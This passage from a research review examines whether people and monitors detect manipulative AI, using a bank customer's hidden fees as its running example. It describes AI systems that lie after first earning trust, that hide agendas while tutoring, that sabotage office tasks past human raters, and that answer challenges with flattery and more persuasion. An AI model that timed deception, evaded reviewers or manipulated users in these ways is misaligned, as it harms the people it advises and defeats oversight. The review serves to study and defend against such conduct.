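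The problem was mistaken expectations rather than a dislike of machines. Selectors expected bots to return 13.7 points, far less than the bots did return, and over time came to expect too much of humans. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people credited the humans with the bots' generosity. In a second study, labelling the bots made selectors avoid them at first, but over the rounds selectors came to choose bots more often than humans. After every round, selectors saw what each candidate had returned, so they could correct a bad first impression.

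The initial penalty resembles a result in *When Trust Collides* (2025), which used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but the two do best jointly by cooperating. Participants were more willing to restore trust in a partner described as human than in one described as a language model.

Pride in one's own judgment, like distrust, can lead people to reject good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a trivia tournament in which skilled teams played with AI teammates. Teams that had started with a wrong answer failed to adopt the AI's correct one 3.9% of the time, while they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. These rates partly depend on how often the AI was right, because a reliable teammate offers more good answers to reject. Still, an experiment that counts only the times people follow bad advice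 would have missed the more common mistake.

### Games against an AI opponent

The word game Adversarial Taboo comes closest to the missing experiment with a hostile AI. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game, in which an attacker knows a secret word, such as "banana", and tries to get the defender to say it in conversation. The defender gets one guess and wins by working out the word first.

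Yao and colleagues tested people against the attacking program with and without knowledge of the game. Those who knew about the game did better, which is evidence that expecting an attack helps people resist it, though the program still won often. But these players knew exactly what sort of attack to expect, not just that the AI was hostile. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a note saying that the assistant will try to get her to open a fixed account. The game also had no harmless program, so we can't tell how often wary players would have wrongly suspected one.

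Simulated games between programs show how much the attacker's subtlety matters. The table gives the results for one of the two defending programs, and the results for the other were similar.

| Attacker's method | Defender's method | Attacker won | Defender won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the word | No defence | 99.5% | Not possible |
| Asks directly about the word | Tries to guess it | 39.7% | 59.9% |
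| Approaches it through related topics | Tries to guess it | 70.8% | 26.1% |
| Approaches it through related topics | Also avoids the likeliest answers | 55.7% | 28.5% |

A defender that looked out for the attack beat the crude attacker most of the time, but failed in about seven games out of ten once the attacker disguised its aim. Avoiding the obvious answers helped, but mostly by turning losses into draws. These programs are far simpler than people or today's chatbots, so the percentages don't apply to them. The pattern probably does, because a subtler attacker gives the defender weaker evidence, however suspicious the defender is.

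In the board game Diplomacy, seven rivals negotiate in private, and nothing binds them to their promises. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues studied games between human players, with no AI taking part. Players marked each message they sent as honest or deceptive, and each message they received as believable or not. These labels identify both the lies players missed and the honest messages they doubted. A computer model that used the conversation and the balance of power predicted lies nearly as well as the players did.

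Meta's Cicero, an AI system built to play Diplomacy, played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Its opponents expected betrayal from everyone, but they did not know that one of the players was a machine. Cicero's success shows that an AI can negotiate well with wary people. But it is weak evidence of how well people detect manipulation, because a player can also win by planning good moves and keeping promises.

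Haggling experiments have a similar limitation, because a deal doesn't reveal whether either side deceived the other. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, describes one in which people and language models negotiated over the price of a car and reached a deal about 60% of the time. The survey also reports that people found tricks for exploiting the models' habits. People who know they are competing with an AI can try to exploit it as well as protect themselves from it, but someone asking a trusted assistant for advice has little reason to try.

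### A teammate that earns trust before lying

Some AI systems help people for a while and then work against them. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale et al., 2025) tested this with 25 teams of three university students, who answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the AI. The team earned the points it had given to whoever answered correctly, and everyone then saw the correct answer.

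For ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. For the next 15, it chose when to lie, and the students did not know that its goal had changed. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team's most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong, so the lie looked like agreement with that player.

To decide when to lie, the AI predicted how the team's trust would change and planned ahead. One version used a formula from earlier research, in which trust depends on the number of right and wrong answers. If both count equally, the average level of trust is:

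trust = (1 + right answers) ÷ (2 + right answers + wrong answers)

After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. One lie reduces it to 9 ÷ 13, or 69%. If the AI lies after a single right answer, trust falls from 67% to 50%. Each lie reduces trust less when the AI has a good record, so an attacker might spend ten rounds being helpful before lying.

The other version, which learned from data how teams assigned their points, significantly lowered scores in the 13 teams that faced it. Scores also fell in the 12 teams that faced the formula-based version, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The researchers compared each team with its own first ten rounds, and no team played all 25 rounds with a helpful AI. Tiredness could therefore explain part of the drops, though it would not explain why scores fell more with one version than with the other.

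The students gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the students learned to distrust it only after it had done significant harm. The drop in points also doesn't mean that the students had detected a lie, since a teammate that had simply become bad at trivia would have lost points too. This distinction hardly matters for the team's score, but it would matter if the students had to decide whether to report the AI.

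A single lie may be nearly impossible to identify in this game. In a follow-up, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models records of the same games without the trivia questions. With ten rounds to examine, the best models could tell helpful from hostile play about 82% of the time, while GPT-4o did no better than chance. With a single round, every model without special training classed the AI as helpful every time. A model trained on 50 rounds reached about 78% accuracy when the researchers waited for it to flag three rounds before judging the AI hostile. As in the Bayesian example, an observer who starts with little suspicion needs several signs to recognize an attacker, who does damage in the meantime.

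### Outsiders who read the conversation later

Someone reading a transcript might spot manipulation that the person in the conversation missed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) paid raters to read conversations from earlier experiments and decide whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. The raters had experience evaluating AI models and could search the internet.

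Two sets of transcripts came from Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. In Web of Lies, an assistant defended wrong answers to factual questions. In Hidden Agenda, an AI that posed as a helpful tutor tried to get people to click a suspicious link, look up someone's email address or run unfamiliar code. Individual raters correctly judged 73% of the Web of Lies transcripts and 78% of the Hidden Agenda ones.

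Those scores are less impressive than they look, because about two-thirds of the transcripts in each set were deceptive. A rater who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67% on Web of Lies and 64% on Hidden Agenda. Xu and colleagues report overall accuracy but not separate rates for hits and false alarms, so d′ is unknown.

In the deceptive transcripts, the AI tutor had succeeded in getting the original user to change a right answer, lose confidence in it or act in line with its hidden aim. Outsiders recognised many of these attempts, which suggests that suspicion or distance helps, but some of the original users may also have noticed something odd and gone along with it. The honest tutor was also easy to recognise. The researchers created its transcripts by keeping the opening of a real conversation and having another model continue it without any hidden aim, so a rater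 could do well just by looking for a strange request.

The raters did much worse on SHADE-Arena, a set of records in which AI agents carried out office tasks and sometimes also committed sabotage. They were right only 44% of the time, whereas calling every record suspicious would again have scored about 67%, so they must have cleared a large share of the agents that committed sabotage. The raters were answering the same question about suspicious behaviour, but the evidence was in routine operations rather than in a conversation.

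### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a judge hears from one adviser, who may be dishonest, and decides how much to believe. In debate, a second adviser argues for the opposite answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, compared the two using human experts who could read a story that the judges could not. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who understood the rules would start by assuming a 50% chance of being misled. Judges got 74% of answers right with a consultant and 84% with a debate.

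In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue over the answers to questions about a story. Human judges who were given a debate answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

Debate probably helps because an opponent has a reason to supply whatever the other adviser leaves out. If a rival bank's assistant joined Ruth's conversation, it would mention the £180 charge. She would not need to be more suspicious or to have heard of such charges before. But the opponent must be able to find the omission and explain it to her. Story questions with a known answer are also easier to settle than whether someone should lock up her savings.

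Evidence also helps automated judges detect manipulation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a test in which judges, apparently language models, looked for manipulation in messages from aligned and misaligned AI advisers. Judges that had either the right answer or the source text found more manipulation in the misaligned advisers' messages. The judge that had neither the answer nor the text rated the aligned adviser as the most manipulative.

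People often check an AI's advice by questioning the AI itself. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasion tactics in the replies. When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics in support. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them.

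Walsh reports a sample of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The figure of 244 sometimes cited for this research probably refers to a larger group of consultants who did the task with GPT-4, including these 72.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to manipulate the consultants, and an honest analyst whose answer was right would also defend it with more data. The study had no comparison group in which GPT-4 replied neutrally to challenges, so it doesn't show how much the extra persuasion changed anyone's decision. But it does show why cross-examining an adviser is weak protection. A confident defence is useful evidence only if GPT-4 is more likely to give one when its answer is right. If it defends right and wrong answers equally well, its reply should not make the consultant more confident. Checking the figures in the company's accounts would be more informative.

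### Whether people detect opponents better

People detected manipulation much more accurately when the AI was an opponent than when it was a helper, but only those judging the opponent had been asked to look for suspicious behaviour. In the sponsored-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of shoppers facing a persuasive chatbot reported bias, while Xu and colleagues' raters judged 73% to 78% of the persuasive transcripts correctly. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a hit rate and the others are overall accuracy. If two-thirds of the shoppers had faced the persuasive chatbot and one-third the neutral one, their overall accuracy would have been about 45%, counting every report of bias in the neutral one as a false alarm.

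Differences between tasks could account for much of the remaining gap. A strange link in a tutoring session is easier to notice than four lukewarm book descriptions. The raters' accuracy fell from 78% with the tutor to 44% with the office agents, even though they answered the same question. That drop of 34 percentage points is about as large as the gap between the raters and the shoppers.

Games also give people far more feedback. The trivia teams saw the correct answer after every round, and a Diplomacy player finds out about a broken promise when the armies move. Ruth might not learn of the withdrawal charge until her roof leaks and she needs the money to fix it. With frequent feedback, people can learn to distrust a bad partner they trusted at first, as the trivia teams did. Jiang and colleagues' players used feedback to learn to trust the bots. Quick detection in a game may therefore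 have little to do with seeing the AI as an opponent.

False alarms are the most serious problem for the claim. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which best isolates hostile expectations, used a truthful AI, so its partisan warning made people resist accurate arguments. The results don't show that suspicious people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The Taboo players who knew about the game resisted a real attacker, but they might have been just as guarded with a harmless partner.

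Believing that an AI is an opponent probably makes people harder to influence, but it is unknown whether it makes them better at telling honest AI from dishonest AI. People's judgment improved most clearly when they had something to check the AI against, such as an opposing adviser or the correct answer. Ruth could use such help without first deciding that her bank's assistant was an opponent.

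## Choosing protections: labels, warnings and training

Ruth could get a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, a fuller notice explaining what the bank has instructed it to do, software that flags manipulative replies as they arrive, or a short course beforehand on how chatbots persuade people. In experiments, the label made almost no difference. The other three made people harder to influence, though not necessarily better judges of advice.

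Suppose that, without any protection, Ruth's agreement that the fixed account suits her rises by 20 points whether the assistant hides the £180 charge or describes the account honestly. A warning that cuts both shifts to 10 points halves the assistant's influence but leaves her no better at telling honest advice from dishonest advice. A warning that cut the dishonest assistant's effect to 5 points and the honest one's only to 18 would be much more useful. Most experiments can't distinguish these two kinds of warning, because they used only an honest AI or only a manipulative one.

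### Telling people that it is an AI

The simplest protection is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this, though it doesn't prescribe a particular design for the notice. In theory, a notice could work because people trust machines less than they trust other people, or because the reminder makes them read more critically.

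*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this idea in the last week of July, just before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the information prompt that had worked best in the levers study. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which they could not skip for ten seconds, then a banner with the same message throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's aim and instructions added. The chatbot was the same for all three groups.

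Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the policy in the control group and 13.1 points in the group that saw only the AI label. These are raw changes, because every group talked to a persuasive chatbot. Small studies often find no difference just because they are small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect below 3.7 points as too small to matter. After they adjusted for people's starting views, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a plausible range from −2.0 to 2.1. That whole range is within the 3.7-point limit, which is good evidence that the label does very little.

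Of the people shown the AI label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But it gave them almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the control group, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the control group remembered seeing an AI label, though they had not been shown one.

Labels also did little to change the effect of written messages, where readers have fewer clues about the author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people policy messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether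 they intended to share it.

Older results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with the same label. Both experiments measured what people thought of the messages, which can differ from how the messages affected them. In a third experiment in the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but thought just as highly of the advice and were just as willing to use it.

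Studies of conversations with chatbots support the same conclusion. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot could argue people out of conspiracy theories even when they thought it was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI. If so, recognising that a chatbot is AI makes it less persuasive but does not stop it from persuading people.

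An AI label has almost no drawbacks, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment it did not make people feel colder towards the chatbot. It is useful to someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a person, for example on the phone. But it can't help Ruth tell an honest chatbot from a manipulative one, because both would carry the same label.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

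Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group also got an intent disclosure. They read on their card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. The card also had quotes from those instructions, including the order not to reveal the goal.

Attitudes in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two. Compared with the AI label alone, the disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (plausible range 4.4 to 9.3), and it was estimated to reduce the shift for all 60 policies. About a fifth of the group did not remember the disclosure afterwards. If it had no effect on them, it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who remembered it.

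These people kept engaging with the chatbot. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 compared with 3.0), and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the control group. They also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. This fits Friestad and Wright's idea that recognising a sales tactic changes what it means to the listener. For example, a striking statistic is less impressive to someone who knows it was selected to persuade them.

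When asked afterwards whether the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, people in the control group averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. Those who saw the disclosure averaged about 5.2. Many people can apparently recognise persuasion without help, at least once they are asked about it in a survey. The disclosure may have been effective partly because people read it before they heard the arguments.

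People who had read the instructions still tended to disagree that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, rating the claim about 3.2 out of 7 on average. Perhaps they didn't consider persuasion manipulative once they had been told about it. Researchers who ask only about "manipulation" could therefore miss people who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

The disclosure combined the chatbot's goal, its method and the order to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The order to conceal might have put people off more than the goal did. Some people may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to look gullible after the explicit warning. An experiment that measured real petition signatures or purchases would help rule that out.

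People who saw the chatbot's instructions rated the methods of the campaign behind it as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, by about a third of a point each on seven-point scales. An honest vaccination campaign would presumably face the same reaction if it were as open. This gives organisations a reason not to disclose their aims voluntarily, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure should be compulsory and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to identify their advertisements and name the sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

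Even a compulsory notice would rely on the company to write it honestly. Ruth's bank could describe its sales instruction as "helping customers find the right product." If the assistant had acquired its objective in training, the bank would have no instruction to quote and might not know about the objective. People may also stop reading such notices once they have seen hundreds of them.

Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by Kynnedy Smith and colleagues, cites earlier research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A customer may worry that refusing the advice will look like accusing the adviser. This seems less likely with a chatbot, which has no feelings to hurt, but the experiments on AI disclosure have not tested for this effect.

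If every assistant with a sales instruction has to disclose it, Ruth can tell those assistants from the ones without one, but the disclosure doesn't help her tell an assistant's good arguments from its bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts, so the disclosure probably weakened the effect of some true and relevant claims along with any false ones.

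### Why some notices work and others don't

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the label and the fuller notice in one experiment with the same chatbot, so the extra information must have caused the difference. Other experiments with warnings suggest what kind of information people need.

| What people learned | Experiment | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful change |
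| AI systems can be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | No detectable change |
| The writing assistant may be biased | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | No reduction |
| Certain books are sponsored | Salvi and colleagues | About 17% smaller, possibly by chance |
| The chatbot leans towards the party they oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% smaller with the stronger warning |
| The chatbot has instructions to win them over to a named position | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% smaller |

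The notices in the first three rows don't state the AI's goal. Someone who learns only that an assistant may be biased doesn't know which way to correct. If Ruth knows that the bank wants her to open the fixed account, she can ask herself what a salesman with that aim would leave out. Specific information also worked well when Costello and colleagues rebutted the particular claims that had misled each person.

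This explanation fits the sponsored books less well, because the labels identified exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. Halving the effect of the sales pitch would have cut sponsored choices by about 17 percentage points, but the largest plausible reduction from the labels was 15, so they were probably less effective than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure.

The wording may be one reason. Shoppers see "Sponsored" tags every day and know they mean somebody paid for a prominent position, but the tag doesn't reveal that a chatbot has instructions to sell the book. Another reason may be that shoppers had little to lose by taking a sponsored novel. The best explanation so far for why some notices work is that they reveal the AI's goal, but researchers would have to test several wordings on the same task to confirm it.

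### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

Smith and colleagues built DISARM to show people, during a conversation, which of a chatbot's replies contain a guilt trip. A notice at the start can't do this because it appears before the replies.

After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and marks any earlier replies that used a tactic. From then on, a small tag appears under every manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, a sentence on how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden incentive it may serve. Users can also open a summary, laid out like a nutrition label, that counts the tactics so far and describes how a healthier assistant would have behaved.

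An early version always showed a detailed list of tactics beside the chat. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the list and found it overwhelming, so the final version interrupts people once and lets them open the rest if they wish.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while people with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less. After adjusting for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a plausible range of 7.9 to 16.3.

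This reduction is larger than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, but their chatbot used facts to argue for ordinary policies, while this one used manipulative tactics for a harmful purpose. DISARM also revealed the hidden incentive, which is a form of intent disclosure. No group saw the incentive alone, so it is unclear how much the tags and explanations added.

DISARM changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their plans. Their trust in its intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale (0.84 standard deviations), while their intention to act on its advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations. When the researchers later told everyone what the chatbot had been doing, people who had used DISARM still rated the chatbot's advice lower than people who had only just found out. An early warning may have an effect that a later explanation can't fully replace, although people may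 also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier ratings.

#### Who would run it

The chatbot chose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM's interface read that plan, so it never had to detect manipulation. Ruth's bank would have little reason to offer her a tool that exposed the bank's sales instructions.

The company that supplies the bank's language model might be able to read those instructions, but it has a conflict of interest because the bank is its customer. It could also miss an objective that the model had picked up in training. An independent app on Ruth's phone would not have that conflict, but it would have only the text to work from, and she would have to let it read her conversations about money.

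Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text of replies but gave up. When two of them labelled the tactics in 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model that labelled the same replies barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). Omissions, such as the missing £180 charge, would be even harder to detect.

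Even a detector as accurate as the Google DeepMind judge would raise mostly false alarms if few replies were manipulative. Ruth would soon learn to ignore the tags or start rejecting good advice.

Smith and colleagues also worry that the tool could reassure people too much. Someone who sees the tags may assume it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when leaving would be more sensible. Everyone in the experiment had to send at least seven messages, so the results can't show how many would have left.

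#### Whether it breeds general distrust

Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups by the end of the DISARM experiment. By then, everyone had learned that the chatbot had manipulated them, which could explain most of the drop. People who had used DISARM lost more trust than the other group on only one of four questions, which asked whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind.

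A warning can also reduce trust when the AI has done nothing wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the published version of DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot had instructions not to make up evidence. The stronger partisan warning still lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 and their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations. These effects are small, but they came from a single message, and people might see such warnings every week.

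Less trust would help someone who believes everything a chatbot writes, but it would be a loss for someone who already checks important claims and now stops asking the chatbot questions. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from average trust scores.

DISARM could in principle help people tell manipulative replies from honest ones, because its tags appear only on manipulative replies. But Smith and colleagues did not test it with an honest chatbot or with misplaced tags. If people resisted just as strongly when the tags appeared at random, the benefit would come from people being warier in general, not from the explanations.

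### Training people before they meet the AI

Training avoids the problem of who runs the tool, because people learn to protect themselves. Most of it builds on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People first learn that somebody will attack one of their beliefs, which motivates them to defend it. They then see a weakened version of the attack with a rebuttal, which gives them practice in answering it. Forewarning includes only the first step, so people know that persuasion is coming but don't learn how to respond.

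Smith and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains that estimated the benefit of such methods at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If attitude shifts have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in earlier research with the PUPPET framework, such methods would reduce the shift by about 8 to 9 points. But the studies in the meta-analysis predate today's chatbots, which can abandon an argument that fails and try another. That makes it harder to know which arguments to prepare people for than when the message is fixed.

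Some newer training teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments. In some online games, for example, players learn how people spread false news. Ruth might learn from such a game to recognise a false deadline. It would help her less against the tactics that appear to work best for AI, which are supplying a lot of information and inventing or selecting facts.

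Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried teaching people about the AI itself. In their tutorial, LLMimic, learners spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate model answers to questions, and then choose which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. They also see how a model picks up stereotypes, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how a chatbot can use emotion and personal details to persuade.

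The 274 American participants either took this tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" options. No real money was involved, though the researchers asked participants to act as if it were.

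The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial. If half of the untrained people had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would have been. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.045), and the plausible reduction in the odds ranges from 4% to 65%.

The tutorial may have made people harder to persuade, but not for the expected reasons. People rated their own understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but this did not explain the result. They felt no more able than the video group to notice when AI was influencing them, or to prevent it. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the result either. The tutorial was interactive and the video was not, so part of the difference might be because the tutorial group was more alert.

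This experiment comes closest to testing whether a protection helps people tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, because it included both a legitimate charity and a chatbot that was only trying to get money. Persuasion fell in all three situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to make people more resistant to both kinds of persuasion.

Some results were encouraging. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.45) and less to the chatbot that was trying to get money ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But only about 11 untrained people paid that chatbot, and the money was imaginary. The comparison is also no longer randomized, because it includes only people who paid and the tutorial affected who did. A larger experiment would be needed to tell whether the training improved people's judgment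 or only made them refuse more often. It would also have to retest participants months later, because the people in this study met the chatbot soon after the tutorial.

### How people push back

These measures don't include instructions for what to do once people suspect manipulation. The 238 people who used DISARM wrote 1,927 messages, which Smith and colleagues sorted into 16 kinds of response to see what people do on their own. Fourteen of these involved pushback. The table groups them into five categories, and some messages belong to more than one.

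| What people did | Example | Share of messages | Correlation with movement towards the AI's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | Thanked the chatbot for a suggestion | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Argued with the content | Asked for citations or gave a counterexample | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the conversation | Asked about other options or refused a request | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Expressed doubt or emotion | Said they weren't sure they believed it | 7.0% | −0.22 |
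| Challenged the chatbot's motives | Asked whether it was manipulating them | 4.6% | −0.08 |

People challenged the chatbot's motives about one-sixth as often as they argued with what it wrote, even though DISARM had told them about those motives. The large share of messages without resistance is less surprising given that roughly a third of all messages probably came before any warning. People wrote about eight messages each, and the first warning appeared only after the chatbot's third reply.

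People who resisted more tended to move less towards the harmful belief, but the correlations are weak. The largest, 0.28, accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for challenging the chatbot's motives could easily be due to chance, and the one for redirecting the conversation disappeared when the researchers used a different statistical test. Pushing back may not have protected anyone, because people who were already hard to persuade would also have been more likely to object.

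Resistance can also protect a false belief. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe how people resisted DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. They found the examples by analyzing transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which resistance was especially important among the people most committed to their theory.

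Some of them dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth." Wardle and colleagues call this reaction negative anthropomorphism, because people attributed human failings to the machine and then rejected its arguments because of them. Others relied on theories about how AI works, such as the claim that liberals program all chatbots. One person refused to keep talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

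A person who dismisses the speaker can reject any message in the same way, true or false. The complaint about naivety has some basis, since language models do repeat errors from their sources, but it would apply equally to a chatbot that was right. Wardle and colleagues also warn that a bad experience may harden people's original beliefs or put them off other chatbots, much as one deceptive advertisement can make people distrust advertising in general.

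Asking for something checkable is more likely to separate good advice from bad, because an honest adviser can usually provide it, while a dishonest one has to evade the question or lie. People using DISARM asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages, although they asked for more specific suggestions in 11.8%. The answer still needs checking elsewhere, since GPT-4 responded to the consultants' challenges with more persuasion. If Ruth asks what it would cost to take her money out after six months, the assistant must reveal the £180 charge, avoid the question or give a false figure that she can check against the account's terms.

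## Judging whether laboratory results hold in everyday life

Most people in these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI for pay. Ruth can close the window after one reply, ring her sister or leave her savings alone for a month. But she has £8,000 at stake and may have relied on the bank's assistant for years. Some of these differences should weaken manipulation and others should strengthen it, so laboratory results could overstate or understate how easily an AI would manipulate someone in her position.

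### What changes outside the experiment

| What changes | Likely effect on manipulation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can ignore the AI or leave | Weaker | People who start a conversation tend to stay |
| They hear other voices | Weaker | The other voices may rely on AI too |
| They have more at stake | Weaker, if they have time to check | Fear and deadlines discourage checking |
| They talk to the same system for months | Probably stronger | They have longer to discover a lie |
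| Nobody supervises the manipulator | Stronger | Crude lies may be easier to spot |

People who start talking to a chatbot seem to continue longer than they have to. In the levers study, participants earned their fee after two turns, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that a manipulator's main difficulty is getting someone to start a conversation, though paid volunteers may be unusually patient.

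Ruth's sister might mention the withdrawal charge without knowing that the assistant had hidden it, much as the second adviser supplied missing facts in the debate experiments. This only helps if her information comes from an independent source. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could also target a person's allies and the social media they read. Less dramatically, the sister might ask the same bank's assistant and pass on its answer.

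People have more reason to check when the stakes are higher, so Ruth might spend an hour reading the account's terms. But big decisions often come with worry and a deadline, which can make checking harder. Researchers can't ethically test how people respond to a false threat of eviction, so they have the least evidence about the situations where manipulation could do the most harm.

Unlike researchers, real manipulators don't answer to an ethics committee. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, that illegitimate persuasion in the real world will also be unethical and unfair. If so, experiments with supervised chatbots may understate the effects of such persuasion.

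### Why sceptics expect small effects

Simon thinks that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce. By these figures, a campaign would save between a quarter and a half of its money, which is useful but not transformative.

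Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied continued the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, texting 10,000 people would bring about 170 replies. In the American voter experiment, about one person in 25 switched their stated voting intention. If the people who replied switched at the same rate, about seven of the 170 would do so.

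A low response rate can also cancel out conversation's advantage over written messages. In the levers study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 10 points, and a 200-word message moved them by about 7. If all 170 people who replied moved by 10 points, the total would be 1,700 points. A written message would match that total if about 243 of the 10,000 recipients, or one in 41, read it as carefully as the paid participants did.

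Tadepalli's argument from the election result is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messages would have produced a late swing towards the side that paid for them. But an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, so the election result isn't a test of the AI conversations that worked in experiments. No one knows, either, how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

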